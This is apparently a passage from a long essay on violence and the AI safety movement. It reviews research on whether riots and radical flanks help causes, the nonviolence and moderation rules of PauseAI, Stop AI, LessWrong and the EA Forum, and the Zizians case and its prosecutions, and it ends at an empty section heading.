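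### Riots and elections

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s measured their effect on votes rather than stated opinions. Wasow compared American counties that had a protest within 100 miles with counties that did not, over the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. In counties that were 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while those in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

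Counties near riots may have differed from the others in ways that also affected voting, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violence. In April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out after the assassination of Martin Luther King. People are less likely to riot in the rain, and where it rained that week was largely a matter of chance, so comparing wet counties with dry ones is close to an experiment. Wasow estimated that the violence reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain before the assassination, or later in April, had no detectable relationship with the vote. Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey, who actually lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

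*Do Protests Work?*, a review on the EA Forum by someone who had donated to PauseAI US, rates Wasow's rainfall result as medium quality and his result for nonviolent protest as low, because that part didn't use the weather. Rainfall studies can also mislead. Neighbouring counties tend to get the same rain, so a thousand counties provide much less independent evidence than they seem to. The reviewer rejected a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests after finding that rain in six of nine comparison periods also appeared to predict the vote.

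The evidence from Los Angeles suggests the opposite. In 1992 a jury acquitted four police officers filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man, and 54 people died in the riot that followed. In a 2019 study, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared California votes on school and university funding in June 1990 and June 1992, about a month after the riot. They treated school funding as a cause linked to the rioters' demands, and used university funding to account for changes in attitudes to education spending in general.

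Across the study's 1,676 precincts, support for school funding rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to support for university funding. The rise was 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. It was larger in precincts closer to the riot, and other large Californian counties showed no similar rise. The researchers think the riot worked mainly by getting sympathetic people to register and vote, and there is little sign that it changed minds. Researchers found a similar pattern after the 2011 London riots. Turnout rose in wards near the rioting, and the Conservative mayor's share of the vote fell by 1.5 points more there than in wards farther away, though he was re-elected.

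Both sets of results could be right. Wasow measured presidential voting in mostly white counties, some far from any riot, while the Los Angeles study covered a local vote in which many people shared the rioters' grievances. Enos also warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s riots are hard to compare with recent unrest because they were far more destructive and took place near the peak of racial tension. But the Los Angeles and London results are hard to reconcile with any general law that violence sets a cause back.

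### Can extremists make moderates look better?

Violence might also help a cause indirectly, by making the rest of the movement seem reasonable. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants first read about a group that used either peaceful or radical tactics, then all read the same description of a moderate group in the same movement. In the experiment about the climate movement, the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

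Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the radicals and 69.3 among the rest, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was the same size in the other experiment, on animal rights. There, the radicals' tactics reduced support for the radicals themselves by about half a standard deviation, more than three times what the moderates gained. Radical demands made much less difference than radical tactics, and support for the wider cause didn't fall.

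This finding counts against the claim that violence always taints a whole movement. However, Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. Participants also weren't told by any politician or journalist that the groups were really the same. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two further experiments in *The Radical Flank*, with 485 and 455 participants, and the moderates gained support in only one of them.

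A radical flank also doesn't have to be violent. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, tried to block the M25 motorway around London. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. If the AI safety community wanted a radical flank, nonviolent protesters, such as people who sit in front of doors, could serve as one.

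### From mass movements to a lone attacker

The mechanisms in these studies mostly depend on support from many people. In Stephan and Chenoweth's study, campaigns won by drawing in large numbers of participants and getting soldiers to disobey orders. In Los Angeles, many voters already agreed with the rioters and could vote within weeks. A person who attacks an AI executive has no comparable group of voters behind them, and is trying to change the policy of several companies and governments at once.

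Terrorism is probably a closer comparison. Stephan and Chenoweth cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7% of the time, and that groups attacking civilians lost public support compared with those that attacked only soldiers and police. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the 53% for nonviolent campaigns, because Abrahms counted different groups in a different way. A terrorist group can at least offer to stop in return for concessions. A lone attacker is in a weaker position, because someone in a police cell can't promise that nobody else will attack.

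One of Yudkowsky's readers offered the Weathermen, an American group that bombed government buildings in the 1970s, as a counterexample, because several of them later held sought-after university posts. But their later careers are weak evidence of whether the bombings helped their cause.

### How an attack could backfire on AI safety

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* cites no studies for its predictions, but research on other movements bears on some of them.

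| Predicted effect of an attack | Nearest evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage turns from the danger of AI to crime | In the 1960s, headlines about riots and public concern about disorder rose and fell with violent protest | Fairly well, for mass unrest |
| The authorities crack down, and banks and web hosts drop safety groups | A week after King's death in 1968, Congress passed a civil rights act that included an anti-riot measure | Some support for new laws; the rest is conjecture |
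| Politicians and AI companies stop listening | Stephan and Chenoweth argue that insiders rarely side with people who threaten them | Plausible by analogy |
| Opponents stage an attack and blame the movement | Chenoweth describes governments infiltrating movements and provoking them to violence | Support for provocation, not for staged attacks |
| The whole movement shares the stigma | Violent groups lose support, but moderates sometimes gain it | Mixed |
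| AI policy moves behind closed doors, and companies cancel outside audits | None cited | Conjecture |
| China abandons talks on AI | None cited | Conjecture |
| Frightened executives speed up | None cited | Conjecture |

The prediction about China would matter most if it came true, because a worldwide treaty depends on American and Chinese cooperation. The Chinese government might well cut off a movement it associated with violence. But it would negotiate a treaty with the American government, not PauseAI, and could do so while refusing to meet campaigners. An attack might do more damage in Washington, if officials there became unwilling to propose anything the attacker had also wanted.

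The claim about executives could easily be wrong, since people who fear for their lives might equally resign, or spend more on guards and otherwise carry on as before. Greater secrecy is more plausible, because a company that has just been attacked has an obvious excuse to share less with outsiders, though it wouldn't necessarily cancel its safety audits.

A commenter answered the argument that campaigners would lose any physical fight with a state by saying that loose terrorist cells often cause states a great deal of trouble. They do, but being hard to catch doesn't mean they get what they want. The same commenter doubted that the stigma of violence would spread to peaceful campaigners, since violent environmental groups are clearly distinct from mainstream climate campaigners and don't seem to have harmed them much. Simpson and colleagues' experiments lend this some support. But a few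 cases of arson and tree-spiking (driving metal into trees to deter loggers) were enough to make "ecoterrorist" a familiar word.

Events since the attack on Altman's home in April 2026 fit both views. Krishnan's reaction from the White House was the guilt by association that the post had predicted. But PauseAI's rally in November drew a large crowd, though nobody knows how many people would have come without the attack.

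Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more support when they openly distance themselves from the radicals, and to gain less, or even lose support, when opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. PauseAI and Stop AI therefore had a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to say quickly that the accused man had never been a member. Public trust in such a statement may depend on whether the group already had rules against violence before the attack.

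## What do the groups' rules forbid, and where do they draw the line?

The AI safety community has no common code, so each group and forum decides for itself what to forbid and how to punish it. None of them allows people to organise attacks on anyone, and PauseAI US and Stop AI had both publicly ruled out violence months before the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. The groups and forums disagree about whether to forbid breaking windows, locking doors and making jokes about violence, and about whether people may argue online that an attack would be right.

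### The protest groups

PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* applies in all of the group's spaces, from conferences to the Discord server, and covers first-time posters as well as chapter leaders. It forbids threats, whether physical, verbal or made by publishing someone's private information, as well as stalking, deliberate intimidation and remarks that dehumanise people for traits such as race or disability. It doesn't mention advocating violence against people outside the group. Someone who wrote on the server that an AI executive deserved to be attacked, without offering to do it, wouldn't break any explicit rule, though a moderator could probably treat the post as a threat.

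People who join a PauseAI demonstration make a further pledge, which those who only use the Discord server do not make. Under the *Protesters Code of Conduct*, protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, not to provoke it in others, to obey the law, and to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police immediately. The pledge gives a strategic reason, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". After the April attack, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* added that such acts are morally wrong.

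PauseAI appoints a safeguarding contact to receive reports and enforce these rules. The contact can respond with anything from an informal chat to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. They can also suspend someone while looking into a report, without finding them at fault. Complaints about the contact or senior leaders should go to an outside adviser, but the code lists that person as "to be confirmed".

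PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* tells volunteers who are worried about something to call the emergency services first if anyone is in danger. They should then write down what they saw or heard, send it to the safeguarding contact, and leave the investigating to others. The contact can go to the police about a risk of serious harm even if the person who made the report objects.

The procedure is sensible, but PauseAI designed it mainly to protect people inside the group. The warning signs it lists are a person disclosing harm, seeming distressed or suddenly behaving differently, suffering harassment, or being in a vulnerable situation. A volunteer who thought a friend was planning to hurt a stranger could write to the same address, and the contact could act, because the protocol allows for risks to the wider community. But the list wouldn't prompt anyone to look for such a plan, and a person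 who talks calmly about an attack may show none of those signs.

PauseAI US has more requirements, which it described in a statement that appears on LessWrong alongside WIRED's report of the November 2025 threat against OpenAI. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to be nonviolent and follow the law. It consults the authorities and the site's security staff when planning protests, and assigns one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. Organisers check the signs and turn away any with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. The signed agreement means that volunteers can't plead ignorance of the rule and that the group can quickly tell a reporter or a detective whether someone was ever a volunteer, though it won't stop a person who later changes their mind.

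Stop AI breaks the law on purpose, so it can't simply tell people to obey the law. It has had a nonviolence policy from the beginning, and counts damage to property as violence. Speaking about violence on its forum is also grounds for a ban. Moderators can apply this rule without deciding whether a remark was a joke or a plan, but the drawback is that nobody gets to argue with the person who made it. According to Stop AI's account in Goldman, the newcomer whom its moderators warned about such talk then stopped using the forum. Stop AI has also applied its rule to its co-founder Sam Kirchner.

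### The forums

LessWrong can't ask strangers to sign an agreement before they read or argue, so its moderators have to decide what to do about posts after people write them. Their approach has changed over the years. In *New censorship against hypothetical violence*, Yudkowsky (2012) proposed letting moderators delete any post that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable people or groups. Thought experiments about aliens or runaway trains would still be allowed. He also proposed letting them delete discussion of other serious crimes, such as kidnapping. He argued that talking about violence makes it more likely and makes the site look bad. He added that even if a criminal plan were somehow a good idea, discussing it on the public internet would ruin it.

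Users raised many objections. They said the rule could cover communists, who often advocate revolution, and would once have covered people who wanted to free slaves by force. Readers might think the arguments for violence must be strong if moderators wouldn't let anyone see them. And once moderators start deleting posts, they seem to approve of the ones they leave up. Several people were most troubled that Yudkowsky's case relied so heavily on public relations. One suggested a moral reason, that the community should refuse to contemplate such proposals "because we're not assholes".

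By 2026 LessWrong had become more permissive. Samin (2026), in *There should be a discussion about LW's policy*, argued that it had gone too far, and Oliver Habryka, who heads the site's moderation, replied. Habryka allows people to advocate violence in general terms against fairly large groups. If someone invited readers to help firebomb a company's office the next day, he would very likely delete the comment, and he would report it to the police along with whatever he knew about the writer. He decides the cases in between one at a time, using American law as a rough guide. Under that law, advocating violence is generally a crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent violence and is likely to succeed.

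Habryka thinks it is better for such talk to happen in the open, where other users can explain why the idea is bad and everyone can see how few people support it. If moderators deleted it, someone tempted by violence might imagine that the community secretly agreed. He adds that people at risk of an attack would want to know about the threat more than anyone else. jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, compares demands for deletion to demands that the police destroy body-camera footage. But another user points out that a site can take a comment down without destroying it. Samin suggests that moderators could hide it from the discussion and keep a copy for the police.

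Samin worries mainly that people already willing to use violence will find each other on LessWrong, and less that a post will persuade ordinary readers to use it. The site is the obvious place to look for others who fear AI, and even an unpopular comment can carry contact details. Samin also doubts that open debate proves much about what the community thinks, because anyone who favoured violence would have good legal reasons to keep quiet whatever the rules were. The site also limits how often unpopular users can post, so they may be unable to reply to people trying to change their minds.

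Samin discloses a history of conflict with Habryka, but the two turned out to agree more than the original post suggested. Both would remove an invitation to attack a named office, and both would allow a debate about when revolution is justified. They differ over comments that describe a violent idea fairly specifically without organising anything. Samin would ask whether a sympathetic reader could use the comment as a starting point for action. In the case that set off the argument, the moderators left the comment up but turned off the user's private messages. That seems a good compromise, since it made recruiting harder and let everyone else keep disagreeing in public. But it only works if moderators also remove contact details from the user's profile, and Samin pointed out that this user's profile included them.

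The EA Forum's moderators have banned at least one person for "promoting violence". The moderator brook announced the one-month ban, adding that bans apply to the person rather than the account and that the user could appeal. Another user replied that the person's public comments didn't fit that description. Whether a comment promotes violence is more a matter of judgement than whether it names a time and place, so moderators who use the word "promoting" should expect such disputes.

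The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum and the EA Global conferences, has a community health team. People can bring it concerns about someone's behaviour, including harassment and other harm between members. Threats of violence are only a small part of its work. The team advises organisers of local groups and can keep a person out of the centre's own events, but it can't force an independent group to turn someone away.

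| Group | Who must follow the rules | What they forbid | Who enforces them | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Anyone in its spaces; protesters make an extra pledge | Threats and intimidation; at protests, also aggression and lawbreaking | Safeguarding contact, with help from moderators | From a reminder to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities |
| PauseAI US | Volunteers who sign its agreement; people at its protests | Violence, lawbreaking, and signs or language that could seem threatening | Organisers | Turning away signs; removing people from the group |
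| Stop AI | Members and forum users | Violence, including damage to property; talk of violence on its forum | Leaders and moderators | Expulsion or a ban |
| LessWrong | Anyone who posts | Organising attacks, but not general advocacy | Moderators, case by case | Deletion, loss of private messages, a report to the police |
| EA Forum | Anyone who posts | Promoting violence | Moderators | A ban, which the user can appeal |

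### Is it violence to smash a window?

*Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, in September 2026. Vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's building. One slogan was "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions, but did not name any group. Mila would be a strange target for AI safety campaigners, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI's dangers.

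Some campaigners who reject violence would call the broken windows violent. Many other people would too, and a movement with a reputation for violence won't repair that reputation by arguing about definitions. Attacks on property can also turn into attacks on people, because the law often lets people use proportionate force to defend what they own, and a vandal who meets a guard may end up in a fight. On this view violence still has to involve force, so the graffiti at Mila wouldn't count.

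The objection to calling property damage "violence" is that English has no other everyday word for attacking people. If a group announces that it has expelled someone for violence, the public needs to know whether that person broke a window or broke someone's jaw. Using one word for both makes property damage sound worse, but it may also make assault sound less serious. It might even make the rule less likely to deter a vandal from attacking people, since the vandal has already earned the group's strongest condemnation and has less to lose.

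A group can avoid deciding whether property damage is violence by forbidding both under separate names. PauseAI US doesn't need to decide whether vandalism is violence because its volunteers have already promised to obey the law. Stop AI can't rely on such a promise, so it needs to forbid property damage explicitly. Arson is easier to classify, and any rule against violence should cover it, because someone who sets fire to a building can seldom be sure that it is empty, and firefighters will have to go in even if it is.

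### Blockades and occupations

Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from Berkeley, began a seven-day jail term on 14 August 2026 after she and other members of Stop AI chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's offices and refused to leave. She may be the first person to serve a sentence for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she was thought to be the first person jailed for one, but San Francisco's county jail had booked Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

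Kaufmyn acted openly and said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm", as in classic civil disobedience. Whoever smashed the windows in Montreal, by contrast, left the police to work out who had done it. People who expect to explain their actions to a judge have a strong reason not to hurt anybody, which is one of the better arguments for treating blockades and vandalism differently.

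In its November 2025 statement, PauseAI US objected specifically to protesters blocking the way out of a building. Chaining a door shut is more dangerous than sitting in front of it, because people can move if there is a fire, but a chain stays in place until somebody unlocks or cuts it. A group could therefore allow its members to block entrances with their bodies but forbid them to lock anyone in. This would preserve most of what makes a blockade a good protest, including the arrests.

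A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion on the EA Forum, argued that blockading an AI company's office won't convince passers-by and will make the protesters look like caricature prophets of doom. The critic also wrote that it is too early to copy the climate movement's tactics, because scientists don't agree about AI risk as they do about climate change. PauseAI doesn't blockade offices, so these objections apply to Stop AI instead. They are also objections to how well blockades work, which is a separate issue from whether blockades are violent.

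Some people who break the law to protest against AI have never agreed to any AI safety group's rules. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses an OpenAI office on 10 August 2026. They unfurled a banner and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the protest with QuitGPT, an anti-AI group. One student organiser spoke about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' influence on elections, rather than human extinction. A PauseAI US volunteer who joined in would have broken their signed agreement, but a Stop AI member could have joined without breaking that group's rule on violence.

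AI researchers have also joined protests that ended in arrests. They were among the demonstrators outside Anthropic's headquarters in November (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*), on the day the company's shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). As more people with jobs and reputations in the field join such protests, more of them will want to know whether their own organisation approves of blocking a door.

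### An outlet or a first step?

After the April attack, some members of Stop AI worried that the public would associate them with it. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack made their nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Someone who thinks AI is about to kill their family may find signing a petition absurd. Joining a blockade takes courage and sacrifice, so it may feel more in proportion to the danger. It also puts that person among colleagues who reject violence and might notice if they began to consider it.

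In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, advises engaging with groups that oppose AI, since ignoring them can breed resentment. He gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed the way employers were introducing machinery and turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. This is a reason to listen to people, but they don't have to break the law to be heard. PauseAI also recognises that some frightened people have lost faith in democracy, and it offers them lawful campaigning and the hope that a pause is achievable. Sizemore's argument holds only if some people would find lawful campaigning too tame and would turn to violence if they had no blockade to join. Such people may well exist, but nobody knows how many there are.

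The opposing view is that breaking the law is a first step towards violence. A person who blocks a door has already decided that the cause matters more than one law, and may find the next law easier to break. If the companies carry on, the protester has been arrested without achieving anything. New friends in the movement may admire whoever takes the biggest risks. Elmore's group forbids all illegal protest, and she removed Stop AI's future founders over it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that their views and actions can radicalise people, a criticism that applies to lawful protesters as well.

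Kirchner's history fits the idea that civil disobedience can be a first step towards violence. In February 2024 he helped with a lawful protest run by PauseAI US, then he turned to peaceful lawbreaking with Stop AI, and in the end he allegedly renounced nonviolence. His case also counts against Sizemore's view, because he had as much of an outlet as Stop AI could give anyone. But he is only one man, and the blockades may not have changed him. He may always have been likely to escalate, and chosen his tactics accordingly. Kaufmyn took part in the same kind of protest and went quietly to jail. The man accused of attacking Altman's home doesn't seem to have taken part in civil disobedience at all. Stop AI says he only introduced himself and asked a question on its forum.

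Nobody can count attacks that people decided not to carry out, so Sizemore's successes would be invisible. The evidence is therefore too thin to show that blockades either prevent or cause violence. Civil disobedience more clearly makes it harder for a group to train its members. PauseAI US can tell a new volunteer to obey the law, which every adult roughly understands, but Stop AI has to teach people which laws they may break, why only those, and what to do when a blockade achieves nothing.

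### Hunger strikes

Elliot Callender, the hunger striker outside Anthropic's headquarters, began posting daily updates on 23 November 2026. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Callender wanted the company to give up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, to stop training AI, and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Several people joined him in skipping a Thanksgiving meal. Reichstadter had previously staged a hunger strike outside the company.

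A hunger strike puts pressure on people without being violent. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go for more than 40 days. The company's staff may also feel responsible for what happens to him. He is in effect asking Anthropic to change course or watch him starve, but this differs from blackmail because he is risking only his own health, whereas a blackmailer threatens to harm somebody else. Anthropic can refuse him, as it can refuse any other protester.

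If a hunger striker will accept only something the company would never do, the protest can end only in retreat or serious injury. Callender set eight conditions and said any one of them would be enough, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). He also asked for a warning that AI might kill everyone, which would be a much smaller concession than abandoning the business. Demands like this give both sides a way to end the protest.

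PauseAI's codes don't mention hunger strikes, and a rule against violence is the wrong way to deal with them. A person who may starve for 40 days is at risk of harm, which is the kind of concern a safeguarding contact exists to handle. Whether or not the striker belongs to a group, its organisers can make sure that a doctor is involved and that nobody pressures him to continue. They should also be careful about praising him, because other frightened people may copy him.

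### Signs, jokes and insults

PauseAI US forbids exaggerated or figurative language that someone could interpret as a threat. The group wants to deliver "a moral message, never a threat", and it can't control what happens to a photograph of a sign once a newspaper has cropped it. Its organisers would surely turn away a sign with the slogan from Montreal, "burn the data centers", and Stop AI's moderators would probably ban a user for posting it. LessWrong might leave it up for people to argue with, since it doesn't name a place or a time. (Whether talk of extinction is itself dangerous is a separate question, and a sign that predicts everyone's death threatens nobody.)

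Some groups extend nonviolence to words that aren't threats. Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Code* rules out violence "physical or verbal". PauseAI went further in 2026, when it publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders. It wrote in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* that it criticises harmful actions, and that attacking people's character is incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has argued publicly that it is wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them.

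Many LessWrong commenters disliked Elmore's manner but thought PauseAI's reasoning was worse. One called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as violence, because communities rely on such judgements to decide whom to trust. If an executive keeps breaking promises, people ought to be able to call that executive untrustworthy. Another user defended the distinction between criticising behaviour and criticising character by comparing it to marriage counselling, where couples can often recover from complaints about behaviour but seldom from the judgement that one of them is a bad person. The comparison gives a good reason to avoid insults, but it doesn't show that insults are violence.

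In the same discussion, one commenter described Elmore's earlier call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees as a call for indirect violence by the state. Habryka and others answered that societies use trials instead of violence. They are right about ordinary trials, which use lawful force. The comparison with Nuremberg is less reassuring, because judges there convicted people under laws the Allies had written after the events. Habryka said he wanted prosecutions only under existing law.

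Funders may define calls for violence even more broadly than the groups do, so a campaigner could lose a grant over fictional dialogue that would draw little attention on LessWrong. According to one commenter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, refused to fund anything resembling a call for violence, including jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence.

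PauseAI has every right to forbid insults, but it would do better not to call them violence. Its code of conduct already bans name-calling without describing it that way. If its organisers ever have to warn the police or an AI company that a member has turned violent, it should be clear that they mean more than insults.

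## What did the rationalist community do about the Zizians?

Ziz LaSota was once a familiar figure in the rationalist scene. She attended a workshop connected with two of its institutions: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for thinking more clearly, and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She also worked on a project to house rationalists cheaply on boats. On her blog, in writing that was public before any of the deaths, she described a feud from that time with a housemate she considered abusive. She wrote that she thought she had a duty not to let him gain anything by driving her out, and that she had considered wrecking his car.

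By late 2019 LaSota had broken with both organisations and was accusing their leaders of misconduct. That November she and three others, wearing masks and robes, used vehicles to block the way to a retreat centre in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was holding a reunion for its workshop alumni. Someone reported a gun. There were children at the site, and the sheriff's office sent a heavily armed team. Officers found no gun but arrested all four protesters, who later sued over their treatment in custody.

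At this point the group had hurt nobody. CFAR's staff knew that its members hated the organisation and would trap its guests to make a point. That was a good reason to keep them away from events, but weak evidence that they would commit murder. The police response may also have confirmed the group's view that the authorities and the rationalists were allied against it.

An anonymous critic set up a website to warn people about LaSota's ideas and the people who followed them. One rationalist who shared the link added that the site might be biased. Outsiders called the group "Zizians", a name its members don't accept.

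### What the group believed

The most important idea here comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Suppose a bully demands something worth 10 to the victim, and the victim would lose 50 by fighting back. Once the bully has made the demand, the victim loses less by giving in. But if the bully can predict that the victim will give in, that encourages him to make the demand, and he may not make it if he expects a fight. Yudkowsky and others developed timeless and updateless decision theory, in which people choose as if they were settling on a policy that others could predict.

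Always fighting can be the better policy, but only if it deters bullies. If bullies always target people who give in, and target known fighters with probability *q*, then people who give in lose 10 and fighters lose 50*q* on average. Fighting is better only when *q* is below 0.2.

LaSota took this reasoning to mean that one must never yield, even when retaliating would make things worse. This misjudges *q*. A police officer who pulls over a car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory and would have stopped the car anyway, so *q* is close to 1 and the policy deters nobody. Under the theory, then, the driver should pull over quietly. Rationalists discussing the case on LessWrong similarly argued that people who think these theories call for wildly unusual behaviour in daily life have usually misunderstood them.

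Brennan is convinced that this belief led to the violence. The members had argued for it seriously for years before anyone used a weapon, and some of those accused had little contact with anybody who could have coerced them. But Brennan also calls any account of the group's inner life speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. No verdict supports Brennan's account of their motives either.

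The group's sense of being at war came from its views on animals. LaSota saw farming and killing animals as an atrocity, and almost everyone she met as an accomplice to it. The group also believed that the two halves of a person's brain could have separate personalities, and that one half could sleep while the other stayed awake. Brennan suspects that the techniques based on this belief left members less able to think clearly.

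### Three deaths, then an alert

In August 2022 the Coast Guard searched San Francisco Bay after a report that LaSota had fallen from a boat. The authorities now allege that she faked her death to escape the charges from the 2019 protest.

By then, some of the group were living on land owned by Curtis Lind in Vallejo, California. In November 2022, according to prosecutors, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham took part in an attack on Lind, who was badly injured but shot and killed another member, Emma Borhanian. Leatham and Borhanian had both taken part in the CFAR protest.

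On 31 December 2022 somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had given up a scientific career and moved to rural Vermont, where she lived with other members of the group. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025) describes how online chatrooms had drawn her in.

Police questioned Michelle Zajko in January 2023 and briefly detained her and another associate, Daniel Blank, when they came to Pennsylvania for the funeral. LaSota was with them and refused to answer questions. Police charged LaSota with obstruction, and she spent months in custody before a court released her on unsecured bail, which required no upfront payment. She then missed her hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group has been* (2026).

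The "community alert" about Ziz appeared on LessWrong in February 2023, while these investigations were under way. That was more than three years after the protest and about three months after the first killing. The alert linked to a longer article about the violence, the police inquiries and suicides among people close to the group. One user later praised the alert for separating what its author had seen from what they had inferred, and for including details in LaSota's favour.

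The same user, considering whether the alert belonged among the site's best posts of 2023, thought few people would have a reason to read it in 2025 or later unless Ziz got back into the news. That was a reasonable judgement about a subject that had dropped out of the news, but LaSota was a fugitive at the time and two of the cases were unresolved. Somebody replied soon afterwards that the alert was unfortunately relevant again.

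### January 2025 and the arrests

Lind was due to be the main witness against the people accused of attacking him. In January 2025 he was killed in Vallejo, and prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with his murder. A few days later, on 20 January, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car on a motorway in Vermont. Prosecutors say the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire. Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed the passenger, Felix Bauckholt.

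The usual count of six deaths includes two members of the group, Borhanian and Bauckholt, who were shot by people outside it. Prosecutors attribute the other four deaths to people they link to the Zizians.

In February 2025 a landowner in western Maryland found LaSota, Zajko and Blank living in trucks near his home. He gave them until morning to leave, then talked it over with his wife and called the state police. The trooper who responded had heard from a dispatcher about an Associated Press article on the Zizians, published the day before, and he suggested that the landowner look the group up online. The trooper later testified that the coverage had made him more suspicious and that he wanted to identify the three before they left. They refused to give their names, and he arrested them. This account comes from WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges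 in*. It is the clearest example in the case of publicity helping to stop the group, and it worked by informing a dispatcher and a trooper who had probably never heard of LessWrong.

### Where the prosecutions stand

| Defendant | Main accusations | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ziz LaSota | Being an armed fugitive; trespassing, gun and drug offences in Maryland | Representing herself in the federal case, November 2026 |
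| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents; lying to buy guns; the same kinds of Maryland offences | Charged with the murders in June 2026; denies killing her parents |
| Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences in Maryland | Released on bail, February 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering David Maland | Pleaded not guilty; hearing scheduled for 23 November 2026 |
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Curtis Lind | Trial repeatedly postponed, as of February 2026 |
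| Maximilian Snyder | Murdering Curtis Lind | Awaiting trial, February 2026 |

Maryland's state trial of LaSota, Zajko and Blank was postponed from February 2026 to June and then to October. A judge also ordered an evaluation of whether LaSota was mentally fit to stand trial. The Star Tribune reported that Blank must live alone and wear a GPS tracker. His lawyer argues that a court shouldn't hold him just because of who he was with when police arrested him.

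Youngblut could face the death penalty. In September a judge held the first hearing in that case in more than a year and told the lawyers that she would now supervise the exchange of evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's defence disputes the official story of the shooting. According to a filing described in *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026), there are reasons to doubt the accuracy and candour of the officers' accounts.

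The case against Zajko rests on ballistics and data from her phone. "We don't have a smoking gun," said the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, quoted in VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). He believes she had help, but said when he announced the charges that investigators did not know who had helped her. Zajko told an aunt at the funeral that she knew who the killer was, but she wouldn't name the person. In a more recent court filing, she suggested that her father might have shot her mother and then himself.

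### The killings do not appear to have been about AI

None of the dead worked on AI. Lind was a landlord who had become a witness, and Maland was killed after he stopped a car. The Zajkos' daughter had quarrelled with her mother over religion and veganism. People familiar with the investigation told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she may also have expected to inherit several million dollars, though Rouse says the motive is hard to know. Nobody has shown that any of these killings was meant to slow AI down, or could have done so.

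The group's concern for animals doesn't explain the violence much better. As one LessWrong user pointed out, none of the victims were farm workers, and killing people in this way does nothing for animals. The violence looks more like a series of private conflicts among people who had committed themselves to escalating. So the argument from stakes, that a few deaths are justified to save everyone, doesn't explain this case.

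Fear of AI may still have played a part in how the group formed. Someone familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that believing the world is at stake gives people "a story in which they matter" and makes them feel that strange behaviour is justified. The same person thought this belief could blur the difference between large and small events, so that a gunfight with the police seemed no more remarkable than an argument about the washing-up.

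### Did the warnings reach anyone who needed them?

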